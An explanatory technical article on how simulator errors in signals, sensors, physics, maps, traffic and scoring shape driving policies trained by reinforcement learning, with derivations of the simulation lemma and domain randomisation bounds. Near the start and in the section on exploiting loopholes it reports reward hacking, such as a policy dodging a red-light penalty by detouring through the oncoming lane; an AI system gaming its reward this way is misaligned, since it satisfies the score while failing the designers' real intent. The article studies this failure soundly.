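# Simulator bias in autonomous-driving training: how errors in simulated signals, sensors and traffic reach the learned driving policy

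## How driving policies are trained in simulators, and what simulators assume

Many self-driving systems learn some or all of their driving in a simulator, a program used in place of real roads. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a system that avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. The simulator modelled the signal as a coloured line across the incoming lane only, and penalised the car only for touching that line while it was red.

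The policy is the trained function that turns what the vehicle observes into steering and acceleration, and the ego vehicle is the vehicle it controls. Simulator bias is a systematic difference between the simulator and the road that changes what a policy trained in the simulator does. This includes differences in how the simulator scores driving. The detour through the oncoming lane is also an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward or avoiding a penalty in a way the designers did not intend.

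Developers train driving policies in simulators because training on real roads is dangerous and expensive, and most driving is uneventful. A policy that learns by trial and error also crashes many times before it drives well. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained policies in Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple, and found that the cars still left their lanes and crashed after a hundred million simulated steps. A full run took about a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km of driving. It took under ten days on one eight-GPU computer and cost less than five dollars per million kilometres, or under 8,000 dollars in total.

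The other reason is that the events that matter most for safety are rare. The Gigaflow paper cites a figure of about 829,000 km driven per police-reported crash in the United States, so ordinary driving records contain few such events. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, has more than 7 million miles of expert driving to learn from and still considers road driving an inadequate source of them. It adds that a policy trained on human driving tends to drive like a human, and the company wants one that drives more safely.

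### The training loop

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) gives sample code in which one simulator step takes two lines. The policy maps an observation to an action, and the simulator then maps its current state and that action to a new state.

The documentation for *PufferDrive*, an open-source simulator from New York University's Emerge Lab, describes each simulation step, which covers a tenth of a second. The policy receives 1,848 numbers. Seven describe the ego vehicle (where its goal lies, its speed and size, and whether it has collided or restarted), and the rest describe up to 31 other road users within 50 metres and 232 nearby pieces of road. The policy then picks one of 91 actions, each combining one of seven accelerations with one of 13 steering values. The simulator moves the cars, checks for collisions, assigns the reward and computes the next observation. The reward is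 plus 1 for reaching the goal, minus 1 each for a collision and for leaving the road, and a small deduction for jerky driving. At intervals, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a training speed of 300,000 steps per second on a single GPU.

This is reinforcement learning. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write its aim as finding the policy π that maximises

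$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy has no other source of instruction, so anything the designers want from it has to show up somewhere in r_t.

Imitation learning uses examples in place of a reward. In its simplest form, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, set out, recordings of expert drivers supply N pairs of a situation s_i and an action a_i. Training then minimises the average mismatch

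$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's network and ℓ measures how far the policy's action lies from the driver's. This needs no simulator, but it has a well-known weakness. Once the policy is driving, its own small errors carry the car into positions that the recordings do not cover, and there it has no example to follow.

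*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training driving policies at comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance software. A policy trained only on recordings settled into a good lane position in 5 of 24 test scenarios. Policies trained in closed-loop simulation, where the policy's actions change what it observes next, did so in all 24. In this simulation, the policy learns from target actions instead of rewards. At each step, a second network, given what the camera recorded some seconds later, computes a path from wherever the policy has put the car back to where the human driver ended up, and the policy learns to predict the actions along that path.

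Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy drive all or most of the simulated road users. This saves computing time and memory because only one policy has to be trained (*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Gigaflow puts up to 150 road users in each world and draws separate reward weights for each road user, so that some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. No driver can observe another's weights.

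That variety is limited because all Gigaflow road users share one model of vehicle motion and one way of setting goals. *SHRED* (2026) notes this and proposes separate motion models and goal-setting methods for cars, cyclists and pedestrians. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) address this in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* by adding a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play training.

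### Kinds of simulator

CARLA is the standard example of a hand-built 3D world. Its towns are synthetic and its traffic follows rules. Cars react to one another and can change lanes, and events such as a pedestrian darting into the road can be triggered when the ego vehicle approaches. A policy can learn from rendered camera images, but rendering slows the simulation. Training in CARLA assumes that its synthetic streets and scripted drivers resemble real ones. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards learning-based planning* that graphical simulators of this type pursue photorealism but lack realistic maps and behaviour.

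Waymax, PufferDrive and Gigaflow do not render images. In Waymax, a vehicle is a box with a position, a heading and a velocity, the road is a set of points, and a traffic signal is a colour. Fu and colleagues deliberately left out sensor simulation because they see choosing how to drive as more a problem of behaviour than of perception. This abstraction makes simulation fast enough for reinforcement learning, but it assumes that another system on the real car will supply equally accurate boxes.

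Simulators can take real streets and traffic from recordings. The nuPlan benchmark uses 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, none of it in heavy rain or at night. In log replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the ego vehicle. This becomes unrealistic when the policy does something the recorded driver did not. If it brakes earlier, the car behind carries on as recorded and runs into it. The camera images do not follow the ego vehicle off its recorded path either. The developers stated in *NuPlan* (2021) that they would not redraw sensor data for the new position. nuPlan can replace the replayed cars with reactive ones, but pedestrians and cyclists stay on their recorded tracks. In four of the 15 collisions that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy had across 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, a pedestrian walked into a vehicle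 that had stopped or was already swerving to avoid them.

Image reprojection addresses the camera problem by using an estimate of the distance to each point in an image to redraw the scene from a nearby position, such as half a metre to the left. Goff and colleagues list several flaws. The method treats the scene as fixed, so a neighbouring driver never reacts to a swerve. Areas hidden in the original image need filling in, and the lighting is wrong, most visibly at night. To keep these flaws tolerable, the simulated car must usually stay within 4 metres of the recorded position. The flaws also grow with that distance, so a policy can use them to work out how far it has strayed and steer back. A cue like this, which predicts the right action in the simulator but not on the road, is called a shortcut.

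A world model is a neural network trained on driving data to predict what follows from an action, and developers can use it as a simulator. Comma.ai's model generates the next camera image from the preceding images and the car's positions, and its main version learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings. Other cars can move in response to the simulated car, but the network's predictions have to hold for actions that the recorded drivers seldom took. The comma.ai model also receives frames from later in the recording, so that each simulated drive joins up with a real one. In one published example, the generated traffic light turns green to fit those later frames, whereas a real light does not depend on where the car is going to be.

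### The Intelligent Driver Model

Where simulated cars do react, a single formula often governs them. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It calculates how quickly a car speeds up or slows down:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\Big(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\Big)$$

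Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, a the maximum acceleration and s the gap to the car ahead; δ is usually 4. The desired gap s* grows with speed and with the rate at which the car is closing on the one in front. Its usual form is

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

with s₀ a minimum distance, T a time headway, Δv the closing speed and b a comfortable rate of braking.

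For example, if a is 1.5 m/s², v₀ is 15 m/s, s₀ is 2 m and T is 1.5 s, a car following another at a steady 10 m/s has a desired gap of 17 m. At exactly that gap, the formula gives −0.3 m/s², which is light braking. If a third car travelling at the same speed cuts in and halves the gap to 8.5 m, the car immediately brakes hard, at −4.8 m/s².

Unlike a human driver, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) has no reaction delay or lapses of attention, and it does not respond to a car alongside until that car is directly in front. It also does not model steering. In nuPlan, IDM cars follow the centre of the lane; in Waymax, they follow the recorded driver's path and change only their speed along it. *nuPlan-R* (2025) compares IDM cars with simulated drivers that learned from data. The learned drivers edge around obstacles, change lanes and cut in, while the IDM cars do none of this. Rahmani and colleagues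 acknowledge that rule-based models of this kind capture aggregate traffic, which was their original purpose, but find that they reproduce the variation among individual drivers poorly.

### Where error enters

Da and colleagues group the causes of problems by the part of the training loop they affect: what the policy observes, how its actions take effect, how the world changes in response, or the reward. More concrete categories are useful for driving, and most of the problems discussed below arise in six places.

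Simulators make assumptions about traffic signals. PufferDrive 2.0 was released in December 2025 without traffic lights, so Sisask and colleagues added their own, which change at random after 0.5 to 10 seconds. Gigaflow also uses random durations, set separately for each light. nuPlan infers signal colours from the traffic. Cars moving through the junction imply green, and cars slowing or waiting imply red. Taken by itself, that rule would treat a driver running a red light as evidence that the light was green.

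The Tartu policy trained on perfect observations. Sisask and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, since real detectors make mistakes and walls hide objects. Gigaflow partly addresses this by adding noise and showing each driver only the 20 nearest road users.

Some errors in simulated vehicle physics are easy to see. PufferDrive's basic motion model has no friction, and in the Tartu team's early experiments, cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could hold. The team then capped the available grip. Timing errors are less visible. According to Da and colleagues, most simulators let an action take effect instantly, while real steering and brakes lag behind the command.

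Each design gets the behaviour of other road users wrong in a different way. A replayed car never gives way, an IDM car brakes for whatever appears in front of it, and a self-play car drives like the policy being trained.

Maps also contain errors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues traced most of the remaining off-road events in Gigaflow to numerical inaccuracies in the map files, which left gaps between neighbouring lanes, some under a millimetre wide. They now treat any point within 15 cm of the road as on it. The Tartu map stores stop and yield signs as the same kind of line. The team treated them all as yield signs, so its policy never had a reason to stop at an empty junction.

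Last, the scoring code defines what counts as a violation. CARLA's scoring penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan's scoring has no red-light term. It multiplies terms for at-fault collisions, staying on the road, direction of travel and making progress by a weighted average in which progress along the route has a weight of 5 and comfort a weight of 2. Running a red light can therefore raise the nuPlan score, because stopping reduces progress and braking hard reduces comfort.

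### Bias, noise and the sim-to-real gap

A simulator can be inaccurate without being biased in the sense used here. If it misplaces the car ahead by 20 cm, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, the errors average out and the policy learns at most to leave more room. If the shift is always to the left, the policy adapts to it, and further training in the same simulator won't correct this. An error also has to affect the policy to count as bias. The wrong sky colour, for example, has no effect on a policy that receives only boxes and lanes.

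A simulator setting can be randomised and still be biased. Domain randomisation varies simulator settings during training so that the policy does not depend on one value. Gigaflow applies it to the yellow interval, the time a signal shows yellow before it turns red. It draws the interval from between half and three quarters of CARLA's default, which is typically three seconds. With that default, every draw falls between 1.5 and 2.25 seconds, so training never includes a three-second yellow.

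The sim-to-real gap is something else again: the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the road, whatever its cause. Da and colleagues define it as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where ψ is a measure of performance, applied in the same way in the simulator (s) and in reality (r). Simulator bias is one possible cause. A faulty sensor on the test car can open a gap with no fault in the simulator, and so can a short road trial that happens to run into an unusually difficult junction. The reverse can happen too. If the performance measure ignores red lights, as nuPlan's does, a policy that has learned to run them loses no points for it in the simulator or on the road, and the gap does not register the fault.

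## Theory: why training absorbs and enlarges simulator errors

The simulation lemma bounds how far a policy's simulated return can differ from its real one when the simulator's errors are small. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to work out how much an agent must explore before it can judge a policy from its own model of the world. The bound applies to any one policy, but training searches through many policies and keeps the one with the best score, which makes the same errors matter more.

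### Small errors over a long horizon

Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability, on the road, that situation s′ follows when the car takes action a in situation s. Let R(s, a) be the reward for that action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulator has its own versions, P̂ and R̂. The transition error ε_T is the largest L1 distance between P and P̂ for any situation and action, where the L1 distance is the sum of |P − P̂| over all possible next situations. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between R and R̂. If J(π) is the policy's expected return on the road and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the simulator, the lemma, as stated by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, is

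$$|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. It is also the highest return a policy can earn. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, or ten seconds in a simulator that runs at ten steps a second.

Suppose the simulator's rewards are exactly right and ε_T is 0.001. The simulator then misplaces at most 0.05% of the probability at each step. This is half of ε_T because the L1 distance counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added. The bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / (2 × 0.01²), or 4.95 on a scale of 100, so a 0.05% error per step can shift the score by up to about 5% of the scale.

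The transition term grows with the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon gives an error more steps in which to occur and can leave the car in the wrong situation for longer. With the same ε_T, the bound is 0.045 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, and almost 500 out of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Reward errors add up without compounding in this way, so an ε_R of 0.001 contributes at most 0.1 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward error is not severe compared with transition error. This conclusion holds for errors of equal size, but mistakes in a scoring rule are often large. If a simulator has no penalty for running a red light, ε_R is as big as the missing penalty.

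The lemma also limits what a developer can lose by deploying the simulator's favourite. Let π* be the best policy for the road and π̂ the best policy for the simulator. The loss on the road splits into three differences:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest return in the simulator. Each of the other two brackets is at most 4.95, so the loss is at most 9.9 out of 100. The loss approaches 9.9 only if the simulator underestimates the best policy's return and overestimates the chosen policy's return, each by nearly 4.95.

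Lobel and Parr also found the exact worst case. With q short for γε_T/2, it comes to

$$\frac{q + (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+q)}$$

To apply their example to driving, suppose each step on the road carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash that ends all further reward, and the simulator leaves this crash out. The policy earns 100 in the simulator and 95.28 on the road, a difference of 4.72. The older formula gives a slightly larger difference because it counts a new share of misplaced probability at every step, including probability that was already misplaced. The two results differ considerably over long horizons. At γ = 0.999, the exact limit is 333 out of 1,000, while the older formula gives almost 500.

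To do this much damage, an error has to be present at every step, always push the same way and lead somewhere with no way back. Most errors don't. An exact version of the lemma, which Jamieson sets out in slides for a University of Washington course, shows what an error has to do to matter at all:

$$Q^\pi - \hat{Q}^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat{P}^\pi)^{-1}(P - \hat{P})V^\pi$$

V^π is the vector of expected real returns from each situation under the policy. Q^π is the real return from taking a given action and then following the policy, and Q̂^π is its simulated counterpart. I is the identity matrix, and P̂^π holds the simulator's transition probabilities under the policy. The product (P − P̂)V^π is the error from one step, measured in lost or gained return. The inverse matrix adds up these errors over all the steps that follow under the policy, with later steps discounted. An error therefore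 has no effect if the policy never reaches it, or if the wrong next situation is worth as much as the right one. Misplacing a parked car by ten centimetres makes no difference on a wide street but can turn a pass into a scrape in a narrow gap.

The L1 distance is an awkward measure for driving. If a simulator puts the car at exactly 10.00 m and the real car is at exactly 10.01 m, the two distributions do not overlap, ε_T takes its maximum value of 2 and the bound becomes useless. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for continuous quantities like position. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The paper's version of the bound requires the expected return to change gradually as the situation changes, which it does not do near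 a collision, where a centimetre can separate a near miss from a crash.

Learned simulators are most accurate in the situations that the recorded drivers encountered. A second form of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* therefore has one term for the model's error and another for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Dann and colleagues express this departure as κ, the largest ratio between how often any policy of interest visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. Suppose a simulator is wrong about one manoeuvre that makes up 0.1% of the recordings. If a policy then spends 10% of its time on that manoeuvre, κ is at least 100, and the error counts a hundred times more in the policy's score than it did in the accuracy test.

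### Why the winning policy looks too good

Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards whatever scores well, even where the score is wrong. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate simulation optimisation bias. They adapted the idea from 1990s optimisation research.

Let ξ stand for the settings of a world, such as masses, friction and delays, and let J(θ, ξ) be the return in that world of a policy with network parameters θ. The developer does not know the real settings and treats them as a draw from some distribution. J(θ) is the average return over that whole distribution, but the developer can only try n sampled simulators and maximise the average over those:

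$$\hat{J}_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)$$

For a policy chosen in advance, this estimate is correct on average. For the policy that wins, it is too high or at best correct:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{J}_n(\theta)\big] \;=\; \max_\theta J(\theta)$$

This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, which is a convex function. The top score in any sample is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy in that sample, so it is also at least as high on average.

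If ten policies all have a true value of 0, and each score has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the highest score overestimates its policy's value by about 1.54 on average, although no individual score is biased. With 100 policies, the average overestimate would be about 2.5. A training run tries far more than 100, but similar policies tend to receive similar errors, so the number of independent draws is much smaller than the number of policies. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Its illustration, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page quotes, has three options and an overestimate of 0.85.

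In the example with ten equal policies, the developer is disappointed but loses nothing, since any other choice would have driven just as well. When the policies differ, simulator errors can lead the developer to choose a worse one. Suppose a cautious policy has a true value of 0 and the simulator scores it exactly, while nine bolder policies each have a true value of −1 and their scores have independent standard normal errors. Each bold policy has a 16% chance of outscoring the cautious one. The chance that at least one of the nine does so, and that the developer therefore deploys a worse driver, is 79%. Something like this is plausible wherever a simulator is less accurate about unusual driving than about ordinary driving.

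Muratore and colleagues give a more fanciful example. A person sits in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, can set only the extension θ of its spring, and wants to fly as low as possible. The height reached on planet i is

$$h = \frac{k_i(\theta - x_i)^2}{2mg_i}$$

where k is the spring's stiffness, x its built-in extension, m the mass and g the planet's gravity. If all the sampled worlds happen to be Mars, the best setting is θ = x_Mars, with a predicted height of zero. On Venus, where the spring has a different built-in extension, the same setting fires the person into the air.

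The inequality compares the winner's score with the average over the distribution from which the simulators were sampled, so it does not cover a road outside that distribution. A simulator systematically harsher than the road could cancel the effect, so that the policy drives better in reality than in training. Sampling more simulators reduces the overestimate, and Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, it never grows as n increases. They used an estimate of the remaining gap to decide when to stop training, and the resulting policies worked without further training on two physical devices, one balancing a ball and the other a pole on a cart.

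### Three routes from error to behaviour

Dann and colleagues write a policy's return in a form that helps to show where a simulator error enters:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The quantity d_π(s, a) counts how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later occasions discounted. Training can change only these counts, and in simulation it changes them according to P̂ and R̂.

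A policy can learn a wrong fact when P̂ is wrong about something that ordinary driving involves, such as how long a yellow light lasts. The policy learns the simulator's value and acts sensibly on it, without exploiting the error. Its driving in the simulator looks normal, its mistakes on the road are fairly predictable, and retraining with the correct value should remove them. A policy trained to follow human target actions in closed-loop simulation can also learn wrong facts, because it still learns from what it observes in the simulator.

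A policy can also exploit a loophole in the simulator. Training then leads it more often into situations where the simulator's reward is too high or its penalty too low, as in the detour around the stop line. These situations may be so rare in ordinary driving that a test of average accuracy misses them. Dann and colleagues describe a model that is 99% accurate on average but fails at a single transition, which the policy learns to visit repeatedly. With longer training, the simulated score can keep rising while real performance falls. When the simulator has a fact wrong instead, longer training mostly makes the policy act on the error more consistently.

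Finally, a policy may never learn a behaviour because the simulator did not reward it. If two policies differ only in behaviour that the simulator does not score, or only in situations that never arise there, they earn equal returns and training has no basis for choosing between them. In practice, another reward often favours one of them. For example, stopping at an empty junction takes time, so if nothing rewards the stop, a reward for progress will train the policy not to stop. Da and colleagues attribute some of these omissions to designers writing the reward while working with an accessible simulator, which leads them to leave out real situations that it does not produce.

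A single fault can affect training in more than one way. The stop-line penalty let the policy avoid punishment by driving around the line, and it also gave the policy no reason to learn what a red light means for the rest of the junction. A longer line would close the loophole, but the policy would still have no reason to learn what the light means beyond the line.

### Training on many simulators at once

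Domain randomisation replaces the single simulator with a distribution ν over simulators. At the start of each training episode, the developer's program draws settings ξ from ν and keeps them until the episode ends. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, define the goal as the policy with the highest average return:

$$\pi_{DR} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

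The behaviour with the highest average score in training can still be wrong for the real world. A car approaching a stop line at 15 m/s needs 14 m to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s², and 28 m on a wet road, where it can brake at 4 m/s². Suppose the policy cannot tell the two roads apart. If it brakes 28 m from the line, it loses 1 point for the delay when the road is dry. If it brakes 14 m from the line, it loses 50 points when the road is wet, because the car overruns the line. If a share p of the training worlds are wet, braking early loses 1 − p points on average and braking late loses 50p. Braking early therefore scores higher on average once p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

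The developer's choice of ν determines which mistake the car makes. With 10% wet worlds, the policy brakes early everywhere, which is over-cautious on a dry road. Reducing the share to 1% makes it brake late everywhere, so it overruns the line on every wet road even though its training included wet roads.

A policy with memory can use the car's response the last time it braked to determine whether the road is wet, and brake at 14 m or 28 m accordingly. Memory is central to Chen and colleagues' theory, in which the best policy for a randomised simulator generally depends on the history of the episode, whereas in a single, fully observed simulator the current situation is enough. One of their proofs constructs a policy that takes the actions whose results differ most between candidate worlds, rules out the worlds that do not fit, and then drives optimally for the one that remains. Developers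 often provide memory with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

Memory helps a policy only if the simulator setting stays the same long enough and the policy can observe its effects before they matter. Tyre grip often meets both conditions. If a simulator samples the timing of each traffic light separately, as Gigaflow does, the policy learns nothing at one junction about the timing at the next.

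Chen and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap differently from Da and colleagues, as how far the randomised policy's return in the real world falls below that of the best policy for that world. One step in their argument bounds this gap. Suppose one of M simulators matches reality exactly, and some policy falls short of the best possible return by at most C in each simulator. The randomised policy has at least as high an average return across the simulators, so its shortfalls add up to at most MC. In the worst case, all of this shortfall is in the real world, so the gap is at most MC.

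With a suitable memory-based policy as the comparison, they obtain a bound of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

where H is the number of steps in the episode and D is the greatest number of steps the car should need, on average, to get from any situation to any other. The shortfall grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as the drive gets longer. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable from one another, the shortfall grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H. For settings that vary continuously, the bound depends on how many of the sampled worlds resemble the road. If only 1% do, it is about a hundred times looser than if all of them did.

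Two of the assumptions are hard to meet in driving. The first is that reality matches one of the simulators, which fails if the real yellow interval lies outside the randomised range. The second is that the car can get from any situation to any other, so that it loses only time by making an early mistake. This fails after a serious crash, because the car can't return to normal driving. Chen and colleagues prove that without the second assumption the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. A policy gains little from its memory if it would need a collision to find out which world it is in.

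Randomisation also does not correct faults that all the variants share. If the developer varies friction, vehicle size and signal timing but uses the same scoring code throughout, every variant will reward the same loopholes and fail to reward the same behaviours. Widening the ranges does not fix these faults, and it makes learning harder. Da and colleagues report that heavy randomisation can destabilise training, and describe methods that start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves.

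### Fitting the simulator to data

The alternative is to measure the real system and set the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. Its weakness is that training then treats an estimate as the truth. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give a small example of how this fails. A quantity x, which could be a car's distance from the lane centre, changes at each step according to

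$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

where u is the correction the controller applies and w is random noise. The true value of a is 1.05, so without correction a deviation grows by 5% per step. The estimate is 1.01. Because corrections are expensive in this example, the best controller for the estimated system applies only a gentle one, u = −0.0424x. In the fitted simulator each deviation shrinks, since 1.01 − 0.0424 is about 0.968. In reality it grows, since 1.05 − 0.0424 is about 1.008, and it doubles roughly every 90 steps. An error of 4% in one number separates a stable system from an unstable one.

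Fujinami and colleagues compared this approach with domain randomisation around the estimate and with robust control, which picks the controller that does best in the worst case consistent with the data. In the example, robust control avoids the failure for any range of values that lies between 0.3 and 1.8 and contains the true one, but it makes stronger corrections than most of those values need. In simulated tests on a slightly larger linear system, repeated 500 times, randomisation and robust control both needed fewer experiments to stabilise the system than trusting the estimate did. As data accumulated, randomisation caught up with trusting the estimate, while robust control improved more slowly. The team proved that randomisation matches the best possible rate of improvement when data are plentiful, but could not prove its advantage when data are scarce.

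Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, got a result more favourable to measurement. They trained policies to swing up a simulated pendulum, then tested them on a second simulated pendulum whose mass and length were hidden during training. With no measurements, the average return was −771 (closer to zero is better). Ten measured runs raised it to −344. Without measurements, randomising over a range that included the true values raised it only to −749. When any measurements were available, adding randomisation around the estimated values made the policy worse.

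The two results are less contradictory than they look. Rizvi and Tomar suggest that a policy trained for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum, which is the compromise in the braking example. Their learning algorithm, in its standard form, also gives the policy no memory with which to identify the pendulum. When they moved the hidden pendulum further from the initial guess, randomisation without data did help. In both studies, the simulator had the right equations and lacked only the right parameter values. Rizvi and Tomar warn that their finding does not extend to simulators with the wrong structure. This is a serious restriction for driving, because the Intelligent Driver Model cannot produce lane changes whatever parameter values it is given.

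A developer can also fit the randomisation itself to recorded data. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study the method of choosing the distribution p_φ under which the recordings are most probable:

$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\big]$$

Here φ is the centre and spread of the distribution, and each of the N recordings consists of a situation s_i, an action a_i and the situation s′_i that followed. They prove that, as N grows, the centre approaches the true settings and the spread shrinks to zero, so randomisation becomes an ordinary fitted simulator. The proof requires that the simulator can represent the true settings and that the data distinguish them from all others. Recordings of gentle driving may fail the second condition, because they contain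 little information about how the car behaves when its tyres start to slip.

Even a good fit may be good in the wrong places. Dann and colleagues object that the usual fitting methods minimise average error, while a policy's real performance depends on the errors it can find and exploit. They propose choosing the simulator M̂ whose worst disagreement with reality M, over all policies π in a set Π, is smallest:

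$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\big|J_M(\pi) - J_{\hat M}(\pi)\big|$$

In practice, they train a second policy whose reward is the simulator's prediction error, use it to collect data from the real environment where the simulator is most wrong, and refit the simulator to that data. They tested this on four standard control tasks, with a physics simulator standing in for the real environment. Policies trained only in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible return in all four tasks. Policies trained in simulators fitted the usual way, to data from a reward-seeking policy, failed in three. The method used a million steps in the stand-in environment, many of them deliberately taken where predictions were poor, which might be possible on a test track but would not be on a public road.

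Real trials can also guide the randomisation directly. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) describes two nested searches. The inner search trains a policy for given settings of the distribution, and the outer search looks for the settings whose policy does best in reality. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) runs the outer search with Bayesian optimisation, which is designed to need few trials. For a car, every step of the outer search is a road test, and crashes are so rare that a short test reveals little about them. Because the test scores are noisy, picking the settings with the best result again tends to overrate those settings.

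## Traffic-signal timing: a worked calculation

Traffic engineers publish a formula for the length of a yellow light, so a reader can work out by hand what happens when a policy learns one length in a simulator and encounters another on the road. The calculations below are illustrations, not measurements of any real policy. They assume that the car approaches at a steady 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and that the policy has learned its simulator's timing perfectly.

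### How engineers time real signals

A driver who sees a light turn yellow needs time to react and then room to brake. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, the car stops within vt + v²/2a. If it keeps its speed instead, it covers vY during a yellow of length Y. When the stopping distance is the longer of the two, there is a stretch of road, often called a dilemma zone, from which the driver can neither stop before the line nor reach it before red. The shortest yellow that removes this stretch is

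$$Y = t + \frac{v}{2(a + 9.81\,G)}$$

where G is the slope as a fraction, positive uphill and negative downhill, and 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. Gravity works against the brakes on a downhill approach, so the yellow has to be longer there.

The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Vehicle Change and Clearance Intervals* (2024) use this formula with a reaction time of 1 s and a deceleration of 10 ft/s², or 3.05 m/s². On a level road, it gives 3.3 s at 30 mph (48 km/h) and 5.8 s at 65 mph. On a 6% downhill slope, it gives 3.8 s at 30 mph. The speed in the formula is the one that 85% of drivers do not exceed. Where nobody has measured it, engineers usually add 7 mph to the speed limit for traffic going straight. A level street with a 30 mph limit can therefore get a yellow of 3.3 s if a survey finds that this speed equals the limit, and 3.8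 s if there has been no survey.

The US has a national manual for traffic signals, and states publish their own editions of it. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Highway Traffic Signals* recommends yellow lights of 3 to 6 s, longer on faster roads. A signal may have several timing plans with different yellows, but within one plan the yellow must not vary from cycle to cycle. The manual also prohibits flashing greens and countdowns that warn drivers of a coming yellow, because research has linked them to more crashes.

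Some places use a uniform yellow instead of the formula. A National Academies guide cites studies that found a uniform yellow of 4 or 4.5 s suits most approach speeds. Similar streets can therefore have a 3.3 s yellow in one city and a 4 s yellow in another.

After the yellow, most junctions hold every direction at red for a moment so that the last cars can leave. Colorado's formula for this red clearance interval is

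$$R = \frac{W + L}{v} - 1$$

with W the width of the junction and L the length of a car. The subtracted second reflects the time that waiting drivers take to react to a new green. For a junction 20 m wide and a 6 m car at 50 km/h, the result is 0.9 s, which Colorado's minimum raises to 1 s. Wisconsin's manual lets a signal extend this interval when its detectors predict that an approaching car will run the red.

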